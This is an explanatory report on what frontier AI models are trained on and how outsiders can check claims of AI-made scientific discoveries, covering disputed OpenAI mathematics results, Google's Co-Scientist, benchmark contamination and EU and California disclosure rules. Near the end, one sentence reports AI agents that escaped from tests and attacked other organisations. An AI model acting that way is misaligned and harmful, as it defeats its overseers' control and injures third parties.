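# Undisclosed training data in frontier AI models and the checking of AI-made scientific discoveries

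## What is a frontier model trained on, and why do scientists want to know?

In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, asked OpenAI whether its newest model had learned from unpublished drafts that he and a collaborator kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By his account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), he got no answer about training. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said the drafts are unlikely to have influenced the model but has not ruled it out. Buckmaster cannot check, because nobody outside the company can look at the model's training data.

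The question matters to more people than Buckmaster. Mathematicians now draft and test arguments in tools that AI companies run, and the companies encourage this. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. Axios described the worry as one of trust, over whether researchers can safely use these tools on unpublished discoveries when the company that provides the tool may be working on the same theorem. The training data also matters scientifically, because when a model settles a problem that had been open for decades, anyone judging its ability needs to know whether part of the solution was already in the text it learned from.

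A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and code that uses them to continue a piece of text. Training means adjusting those numbers, and training data is all the text and other material a company uses to adjust them, at any stage of the model's development.

### How a company makes a model

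Developers build a frontier model in stages. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on openness, defines a stage as "each identifiable step that constitutes a substantive change to the model", and *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a paper on what developers disclose about pretraining, uses that definition. Developers divide and name the stages differently, but pretraining comes first.

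In pretraining, the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which the model has to continue. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually comes next, its penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to more text. The first predictions are close to random, but after trillions of tokens the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of mathematics, since all of these help it predict the next token. The result is a set of adjusted parameters, with no index of which documents changed which parameters.

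*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form OpenAI filled in under the European Union's AI Act, outlines the training data for one of the company's recent models. The data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Those are the top brackets on the form, so the true amounts could be several times larger. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026; and non-public data from partners and other third parties, whom OpenAI does not name. They also include people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. The list therefore includes the kind of material Buckmaster asked about, but it does not establish whether OpenAI used his own. OpenAI also does not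 specify in the form which sources it used at which stage of training.

The later stages, together called post-training, turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and works through problems. The whole training sequence is public for the Swiss model Apertus. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continue pretraining an earlier version of the model on new text, images and audio. The model then goes through supervised finetuning, in which it imitates example answers to example requests. After that it practises on problems with checkable answers. Next, training on pairs of answers to the same request makes the answer marked as better more likely. The smaller of the two Apertus models goes through one more stage, which trains it towards a published charter of values.

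The practice stage, which Xu and colleagues call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, probably matters most for mathematics. The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an integral with a known value or a piece of code that has to pass certain tests. It writes several attempts, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the kind of reasoning that succeeded more likely next time. This stage needs little human prose, because the company supplies problems and a way of checking them, and the model itself writes most of the text that shapes its parameters. Whoever picks the problems therefore strongly influences what the model becomes good at. OpenAI explains in the data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes,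 but it does not say there what problems they practise on.

Frontier models are also trained on text written by earlier models, which OpenAI says it uses increasingly. For GPT-6 Astra, it generated this synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models from OpenAI and third parties. It did so where other material was scarce, and to produce examples of reasoning, coding and following instructions. OpenAI also had experienced professionals create data representing their everyday work. Synthetic data makes it harder to trace an idea to its source, because a new model may have learned it from an older model's rewording of something a person wrote.

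A finished model can also take in material while it works, without being trained on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system of agents, which are copies of a model that act in many steps and use tools. These agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code. They exchanged messages within groups, and OpenAI's staff used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to other groups. Everything an agent could read this way counts as run-time access, which affects the current task but does not change the model's parameters.

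Buckmaster had asked whether the model had access to his Codex sessions and whether it had trained on them. A truthful "no" to the first question would not answer the second. An agent opens a file at a particular moment, and a company that keeps logs can search them for it. There is no comparable moment when a model uses a text it trained on months earlier.

### Checkpoints and cutoffs

Training produces a long series of models, and a checkpoint is a saved version from one point in that series. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a set of language models built for research. The training program saved a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens, and the researchers released 386 of them along with the order in which the data went in, so anyone can regenerate the data behind any step. The makers of another research model, described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), released checkpoints from every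 major stage. OpenAI, by contrast, writes in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that it encrypts the model's checkpoints and restricts access to them, mainly because of what the model can do in a cyberattack.

OpenAI attributes its ten mathematical results of August 2026 to "an internal version of Astra", which may not be the version that customers got in September. The agents working on Navier–Stokes also changed models partway through. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August, put it to work on 1 September, and moved the agents to a version with further training when one became available. Four days is very little time to pretrain a frontier model from scratch, so "training" here probably means a later stage applied to an existing model, but OpenAI does not say. Anyone who wants to know what was in the training data therefore has to ask about each checkpoint that did some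 of the work.

The training cutoff is the date of the latest material in a model's training data. It can rule out some sources, because a model cannot have trained on a draft written after the cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of collection, four weeks before the model went on sale in Europe. The company's web crawl for the model ended around May, so the newest data must have come from some other source, perhaps partners, users, hired professionals or other models. A single cutoff date does not show that collection from different sources ended at different times. OpenAI gave no cutoff for the internal model in its Navier–Stokes announcement.

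### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much of a model outsiders can examine depends on what its maker releases. GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, which means that OpenAI keeps the parameters and training data, and others use the model through a service. The internal model behind the Navier–Stokes result was even more closed when OpenAI announced the proof, because the public could not use it at all.

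Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run the model on their own computers. This makes many experiments possible, including some that a company would not allow on its own service. But Xu and colleagues point out that the makers of even the strongest open-weight models typically publish the weights without the data or code used to produce them. The weights also come with no list of what the model was trained on.

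A fully open model also comes with its training data. All the datasets used to train Apertus 1.5, for example, are available for download, with their versions and licences listed. Someone in Buckmaster's position who suspected Apertus of training on his writing could download them and search for his own sentences. The search might miss a rewording, but he would not have to rely on anyone else's account of what the data contains. He would also have less reason to be suspicious, since the project trains only on openly available data.

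However, the models making the discoveries are not the ones scientists can inspect. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published a ranking on 27 October in which closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best model in the open-weight group, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46, though its maker had not yet released the weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led among models whose weights were already public. The gap between the closed and open-weight groups had grown from 3 points to 12. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones.

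### What Lean checks

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes Lean as a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. To use it, a person or a model rewrites the theorem and its proof in Lean's notation, breaking the argument down until every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The computer checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that anyone can repeat the check, so nobody needs to take the company's word for the mathematics. Human readers still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they had in mind. For the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra did the rewriting and verification in 17 hours, and Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But Lean can't help answer Buckmaster's question, because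 a proof passes or fails in the same way whether its main idea came from a textbook, the model's own search or a stranger's draft.

### The announcements

The questions about training data mainly concern three announcements that OpenAI made in 2026. In each, the company reported results from a model it had not released at the time.

- 1 August: ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade, among them a proof that non-sofic groups exist (groups that finite permutations cannot approximate). OpenAI published a Lean version of each argument. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, remarked the same day that there was no news of how many other problems the company had tried without success.
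- 8 September: a proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and feels only a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in finite time. This settles one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.
- 6 October: 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from the same internal model as the Navier–Stokes proof. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that many of the proofs, though not all, came with Lean versions.

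## What has to be checked when a company says its AI made a discovery?

When a company announces that its AI has settled an open problem, it makes at least five claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true. For example, a correct proof may have been published fifty years earlier, or the model may have found a new proof only because an employee gave it the decisive hint. The table lists the claims, the evidence that would support each one, and who has it.

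| Claim | Supporting evidence | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result is correct | A proof that a computer or experts have checked; in laboratory science, experiments | Anyone, once the company publishes the proof; laboratories |
| The result is new | A search of the literature, and the judgement of people who know the field | Mostly the public |
| The model found it without human steering | All prompts, logs of every run including failures, a record of who chose the problem | The company |
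| It does not rest on someone's unpublished work | The training data of each checkpoint involved, logs of what the model read while working, dated drafts from any possible source | The company and the possible source |
| Others could repeat it | Access to the same model, tools and instructions, with enough computing power | The company |

Outsiders can check correctness and novelty largely by themselves. For the rest they need material that the company holds and usually keeps.

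### Correctness

Mathematics is the easy case, because a program called Lean can check the proofs. For the ten results of August 2026, OpenAI had the model itself write the Lean versions.

The formal statement still has to match the question mathematicians were asking. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. Definitions can cause the same problem. If the Lean definition of "sofic" were slightly stricter than the usual one, some well-understood group might not meet it. Lean would then accept a proof that this group is non-sofic, even though the original question was still open. So someone who knows group theory has to read the definitions and the final statement, though not the proof itself. This is especially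 worth doing when the same model found the argument and wrote the formal version, because it could misread the question the same way both times.

A matching statement with an accepted proof settles correctness. It has no bearing on the other four claims.

### Novelty

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, credited GPT-5 in a post with solving ten Erdős problems, which he described as "previously unsolved", and with partial results on another eleven. These are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that catalogues them, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Bloom's site listed them as open, which meant only that he knew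 of no solution. Weil deleted the post.

The solutions were correct, and Lean versions of them would have passed verification. Finding a forgotten paper that the keeper of the list had missed is useful, but it takes a different ability from proving a theorem. People noticed quickly that the solutions weren't new because the earlier papers were public and Bloom knew what "open" meant on his own site.

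The ten results of August 2026 were a harder case because the theorems were new but used some existing ideas. OpenAI itself stated in the 249-page document presenting the results that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports. Specialists then went through the proofs and recognised recent work, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

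Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and colleagues found that the key step in the proof that non-sofic groups exist combined ideas from two papers, one from 2016 and one from 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". He later raised a separate question about his own ChatGPT conversations. Fournier-Facio argued that the two papers showed mathematicians had not been stuck. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the rest. OpenAI changed its announcement, which now calls the problems "long-standing", though the original wording could be defended because progress towards a result is not quite progress "on the main result".

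OpenAI's sphere-packing result concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. In a standard method due to Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, any function that meets certain sign conditions, together with its Fourier transform, gives an upper limit on the density, and better functions give tighter limits. OpenAI's account of how the model reached its proof presents the Mellin transform, which rewrites a function of distance in terms of powers of distance, as a first new idea. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objected in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that the same step appears prominently in a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, which OpenAI did not cite. A Google search for the obvious terms had returned that paper first.

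Miller suggested that OpenAI may have been careless about citations, or that the model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer tell where an idea came from. He also wrote that the 2016 paper was "surely used" in training and asked what else could explain the similarity. But a strong model might try the Mellin transform unprompted, because it is a standard tool, and a model with web access could have read the paper while it worked. Training on the paper is still quite likely, since it is public. How the model arrived at the idea hardly matters for the complaint about credit, because an author has to cite earlier work even after rediscovering it independently.

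It is less clear how much the step contributes to the proof. Scientific American says the proof depends on it. Miller was milder, saying he was "deeply impressed" by the new bound and comparing the case to an academic who claims a stunning result while plagiarising less critical details.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The company planned small updates to the paper that week. But Miller and Fournier-Facio's questions were not about correctness, and Miller wrote on 16 August that OpenAI had still not answered him.

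Both disputes show why novelty needs checking step by step. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tests the automated checks that AI research systems use to filter out old ideas. Its tests include 100 research proposals, each with one earlier contribution spliced in. A good check should keep such a proposal and flag the borrowed part. The best existing check kept 76 of the 100, and a new one that judges each claim separately kept 91. But no literature search, automated or human, can find an idea that nobody has published.

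### Human steering

OpenAI says that its system generated the mathematical arguments in the August results and that people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions. For each solution, it also released the model's narration of its thinking, which helps mathematicians follow the ideas but is a retelling. To judge how much people steered the work, a reader would need the prompts, the number of attempts, and a record of what staff did with promising but unfinished attempts. The price of about $2,000 for all ten results doesn't provide this information. It covers the tokens "needed to find solutions", and noze points out that it leaves out the model's training and the human work around it.

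Even the names of the people involved can be hard to establish. OpenAI's paper disproving Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 listed only "OpenAI" as its author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts that an earlier post there had named the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the result was an achievement of the whole company and that the blog shouldn't single out the people at the end of the process. Crediting the whole company may be fair to his colleagues, but it leaves outsiders knowing less about who did what.

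Steering also varies in degree, and choosing among a model's answers is one of its weaker forms. Google's Co-Scientist is a system of agents, built on the company's Gemini models, that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in tournaments. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) state in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that experts took part in all three of its laboratory tests. In the test on leukaemia drugs, oncologists received the system's thirty top-ranked candidates, the team tested five in the laboratory, and three of those inhibited the cancer cells. Both the system and the people who narrowed the list contributed to this success, but the published results can't be used to determine how much each contributed.

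Publishing the prompt helps readers check a claimed AI discovery because it shows how far the researcher had narrowed the problem before the system began. Gary Peltz of Stanford, who used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, told PsyPost in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that the data in his paper came from a single prompt, which the paper includes. He had prepared the prompt carefully, naming both the area to search and the experimental methods.

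### An unpublished answer in biology

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A hypothesis about bacteria becomes credible through experiments, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) concedes that even automated laboratories must wait for cells to grow. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, biologists at Imperial College London, avoided this wait when they tried an early version of Co-Scientist in 2024. Costa first asked it about a problem in his own field and received five hypotheses that would have taken many months to test. Penadés then suggested a question that they had already answered in the laboratory but not yet published.

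The question concerned stretches of DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, which can carry antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, typically have a head (the capsid), which holds their DNA, and a tail, which attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. As Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains, cf-PICIs build their own heads but no tails, so they can't infect anything alone. Yet they occur in more than 200 bacterial species. The biologists had worked out that the heads leave the cell without tails and then join tails from different phages, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

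Within two days, Co-Scientist returned its top-ranked hypothesis, that the heads interact with the tails of diverse phages. Penadés was shocked. He told the BBC, in *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, that he had written to Google to ask, "you have access to my computer, is that right?" Google said it did not.

There is some independent evidence that the manuscript stayed private. In an interview republished in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Costa said the team had kept the finding secret because they wanted to patent it. He couldn't say whether they had already submitted the manuscript to a journal when they ran the test. If they had, a few more people would have seen it, though nothing suggests that any of them passed it on. Google's answer, as the BBC reported it, was about access to a computer and did not cover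 everything in Gemini's training data.

The writer David Gerard, quoted in ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), wrote that Co-Scientist had solved the problem because it had received the team's previous paper, which contained the answer. That paper, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues' *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023), had already reported that cf-PICIs "only hijack phage tails to produce infective particles". Google's paper describes the input as "minimal background information", but Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that it included the research question, an introduction and a list of references. In any case, the system could search the web, where the 2023 abstract was available.

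The critics were right that a large part of the idea was public, but calling that part "the answer" goes too far. *PICI thieves* (Schmidt, Faith and Secor, 2023), a commentary published alongside the 2023 paper, describes the elements as stealing tails from their helper phages, the ones whose machinery they normally exploit. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He et al., 2025) later tested whether the heads could also join the tails of other phages and so reach distantly related bacteria. Co-Scientist still had to get from one phage's tails to the tails of many.

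Penadés gives much the same account. In the interview he said the pieces had been there for years, but his team had missed the connection because they assumed whatever leaves a burst cell already has a head and tail. Co-Scientist connected the pieces without that assumption. It also pointed to the two proteins where head and tail join, which the team knew were important. But it did not explain where or when the joining happens, and when the team asked it for more, Penadés said, "the reply was crap". He added that they had given other AI systems the same input and none had come close. If the input had contained the complete answer, at least one should probably have found it. That comparison is informal, and Penadés and Costa co-wrote Google's paper, although they say they received no money from the company.

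This case is easier to assess than most because the possible source was known. Critics could read the 2023 paper, see which part of the hypothesis it contained, and discount that part. If the possible source had been an unpublished draft, only its author and perhaps the company could have done this.

### When the company has seen the questions

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes all or part of the answer to a problem later used to test what the model can do. A controversy in January 2025 shows how even the possibility of contamination weakens a result. The research organisation Epoch AI had commissioned FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, as a test. The problems were "new and unpublished", so that no model could have trained on them. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that earlier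 models had scored below 2%. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%.

It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath, and that its contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing this until the day of the o3 presentation. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had a "verbal agreement" with Epoch AI not to use them in training. It had not answered Meyer's question about whether it had trained on them anyway.

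Simple arithmetic shows why access matters. If a model can solve a share *a* of unseen problems and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the test, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. A model that can solve only 2% of unseen problems therefore scores 25% once it has memorised about 23% of the test. The same score can come from a large advance in mathematical ability or from no advance. Meyer reports no evidence that o3 had memorised any answers, but the score alone couldn't rule out memorisation.

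A company that knows what the test problems look like can also help its model without having it memorise them, by choosing similar problems for it to practise on. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, asked OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". Indirect training would be much harder to detect.

Epoch AI had one real safeguard, a hold-out set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. If a model does about as well on these as on the rest, memorisation can't explain much of its score. A famous open problem such as Navier–Stokes has no hold-out set, so once a model has solved it, nobody can repeat the test on a fresh version. The nearest substitute is to try the same model on other problems of similar difficulty whose history is known.

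The First Proof challenge of February 2026 tested AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had kept unpublished. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia solved six within the allotted week, the best result. Even this design depends on how the organisers prepared the problems, because a problem that was never published can still be in an AI company's records if one of its authors worked on it in that company's chatbot.

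### Repeating the result

Anyone can rerun a Lean check, but that only verifies the proof again. To repeat the discovery, a second team would have to give the same model the same problem and see whether it finds a proof. Models produce somewhat different text each time, so one success doesn't show whether the model would succeed nine times in ten or once in a thousand. The company can measure the success rate by running the model repeatedly, and could publish the result.

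Outsiders mostly can't reproduce a discovery that a company credits to its AI. OpenAI obtained the August results with a version of Astra that the public did not have. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, raised a similar problem with Co-Scientist in 2025. She told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper" that revealed few technical details, and that scientists would have to work with Google to replicate it. Later access to a product helps only partly, because the model may have changed by then and the published solution may be in its training data or available through a web search. A second success would therefore be weak evidence for the original claim.

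### Does it matter where a theorem came from?

One could object that most of this is beside the point, because a true theorem is true wherever it came from. The objection holds completely for correctness, and it also holds for use. OpenAI lists five papers that build on its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. One of them disproves another well-known conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers. The mathematicians who wrote these papers needed the disproof to be right and needed to understand it, but they did not need to know what the model was trained on.

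A correct proof doesn't show who had the idea first, and mathematicians get jobs and grants partly for that credit. Miller could at least point to a dated public paper. Someone whose idea exists only in a draft or a chat has to persuade others that the record is genuine, that it came first, and that the company's model had some way of learning from it.

The objection also fails for conclusions about what models can do. Suppose a model proves a conjecture after training on a draft that contains the main idea. The theorem is still true, but the proof is much weaker evidence than the announcement implied that the model could solve a different problem for which no such draft exists. Governments and companies that used such results to judge how fast AI is advancing would overestimate its progress.

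It would be unreasonable to demand a complete list of the sources a model learned from, just as it would be for human mathematicians, who also absorb ideas from talks, conversations and half-remembered papers. But colleagues can ask a mathematician whether she had seen a particular draft, and they often know whose seminar she attended. Fournier-Facio asked only that OpenAI be held to the academic standards that apply to everyone else. The achievement would still have value if the model had seen such a draft. Finishing a proof from someone else's partial draft can be very hard, and the Co-Scientist case suggests that combining known pieces is a real ability that some systems have and others lack. But having seen the draft would change how much of the discovery to attribute to the model, and who else should get credit.

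## Why can outsiders not see what a closed model was trained on?

A company could publish its training data so that scientists can check it, as the makers of Apertus do, or keep the data private and let someone trustworthy search it. The companies with the strongest closed models publish only general descriptions of their data. Regulators and courts have tried to get more information, with mixed success.

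### What companies publish

Companies usually release a model with a system card or model card, which mostly covers the model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the content of the training data in one sentence: the model "was trained on diverse datasets and filtered through our data processing pipeline", partly to reduce personal information. This would be true of almost any language model. OpenAI is more precise elsewhere in the card, where it gives the model's resistance to one kind of attack as 99.79%.

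The card in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* is slightly more informative. It describes "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the think tank Open Future, concludes that the training-data passage in Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro falls short even of the EU's disclosure format, which Open Future considers too lax. Google published the card for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5, so late that British lawmakers took an interest, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

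The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies more systematically, scoring each out of 100 on indicators grouped into 15 areas, such as data acquisition and model access. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, or 41 on the project's website. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. They also found that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

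Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave IBM a score of 95, so a company can sell AI models and still disclose a great deal. But IBM's models don't compete for the top of the capability rankings, so IBM probably gives away less by being open.

### Are there good reasons for the secrecy?

Competition is the most obvious reason. The sources a company uses, and their proportions, help determine how its model compares with a rival's. Finding a good mix takes expensive experiments, and a competitor with the full list could skip many of them. That is a good reason not to publish the list, but a much weaker reason to keep out an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The case is weaker still if the auditor only has to report whether one particular draft is in the data, because that answer gives a rival almost nothing to copy.

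Privacy is at least as strong a reason against publication. Some of the training data comes from users' conversations, and removing names doesn't make these safe to publish, since a specialist might recognise the author of an unpublished proof from its method alone. But companies can search private data without publishing it. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), a post opposing the newspaper's demand for users' chats, mentions that the company had offered to run targeted searches and hand over only the relevant conversations. An auditor could work in much the same way. If a mathematician asks about his own drafts and can show that the account is his, most of the privacy at stake is his own.

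Security is a reason to control access carefully. Someone who knew which websites a crawler visits could plant text there for the next model to learn from, and some of the data may be dangerous in itself. An auditor could avoid most of this risk by working on the company's premises, on computers with no internet connection.

Companies have less incentive to talk about copyright. A detailed list of training data would show authors and publishers which of their works a company had used, and some would sue. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) notes that the companies' disclosures under EU law mention none of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training. The legal risk does extend to sharing data with an auditor, since a court might order the auditor to hand over the findings. A company that believes its training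 was lawful could still reasonably want to avoid the cost of proving it, but other people have little reason to accept that as a justification for secrecy.

The remaining reason is volume, which makes a thorough search expensive and a negative result less certain, but doesn't make the search impossible. Ten trillion tokens is roughly 7.5 trillion English words, which would take a person about 57,000 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. The same text takes up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. A computer can search it for a distinctive sentence or formula, though finding a reworded version is harder.

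So most of these reasons justify hiding the data from the public much better than hiding it from an auditor. A company could also invite an auditor voluntarily.

### The European Union's form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose AI model. They must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The duty also covers open-source models, and a company that keeps training a model after release must update its summary every six months, or sooner after a material change (WilmerHale, *European Commission Releases Mandatory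 Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*).

The template asks about public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and any other data used at any stage from pretraining to post-training. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for accepting broad size ranges instead of the exact amounts Open Future had wanted.

Companies were slow to comply. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries in the required format. The number of published summaries grew quickly around 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that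 seemed to need one but had none, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, and a related model's summary may cover some of these models.

The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
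| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The answers about crawled websites show why the usefulness grades are low. The template has a field for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI filled it with kinds of site, such as legal resources, document-sharing services and "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, includes "math sites" and top-level domains such as .com, .org and .net among its answers. AI Accountability Lab found in August that most companies also name Common Crawl without saying which version they used. Common Crawl labels its collections by date, so an author who knew the version could look up whether it included her web page.

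Buckmaster would probably turn first to the part about user data, which has two yes-or-no questions. OpenAI answered "no" on whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with that model, and "yes" on interactions with its other products. The "no" may mean only that the public had not yet used Astra. For the other products, OpenAI writes only that it "may use" interactions, so readers can't tell how much it did use. Anthropic answered "yes" to both questions. It may train on chats and coding sessions if the user allows this or sends feedback, and also on data from employees' use of internal models. The employee data could matter for scientific discoveries, because if an employee guides an internal model through a hard problem, a later model could learn from the record.

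Even a perfect summary of the training data wouldn't show whether a company had used one particular conversation. A mathematician's 20,000-token draft would make up two parts in a billion of a 10-trillion-token collection, so the company would tick the same boxes and write the same descriptions with or without it.

OpenAI states that the types and quantities of data in its form apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a reader can't use the form to tell one checkpoint's data from another's. The form also gives the date a model went on sale in the EU, which an internal model doesn't have. Since the Act exempts research activities, a company could probably announce a discovery made with an internal model long before it had to summarise that model's training data.

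### California's law

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems that the public in California can use. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points (a general range is enough), when the data was collected, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law does not require developers to publish the datasets or let anyone search them, and it contains no penalty of its own.

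AB 2013 has the same limitation as the European form for a scientist with a question about one draft. A developer can truthfully state that its datasets contain personal information and conversations with users without revealing whose they are. Orr (2026) makes a broader objection in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, arguing that both laws focus on what datasets contain and leave the practices and reasoning behind them hidden. For a disputed proof, the missing information would include why a company kept some user conversations for training and discarded others.

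### How far has enforcement got?

The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrections, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent AI companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the office is also investigating whether companies' public summaries comply with the Act. The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, but these concern AI agents that escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. A spokesperson quoted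 on 6 December said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Office's power to demand documents could in principle reveal much more to it about the training data than the public form does. Companies would send these documents in confidence, so they would help a regulator more than a mathematician. The office now has a tool for complaints, but its job is to enforce the Act, which doesn't forbid a company to train on a conversation when the user's settings allow it.

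### What the New York Times could see

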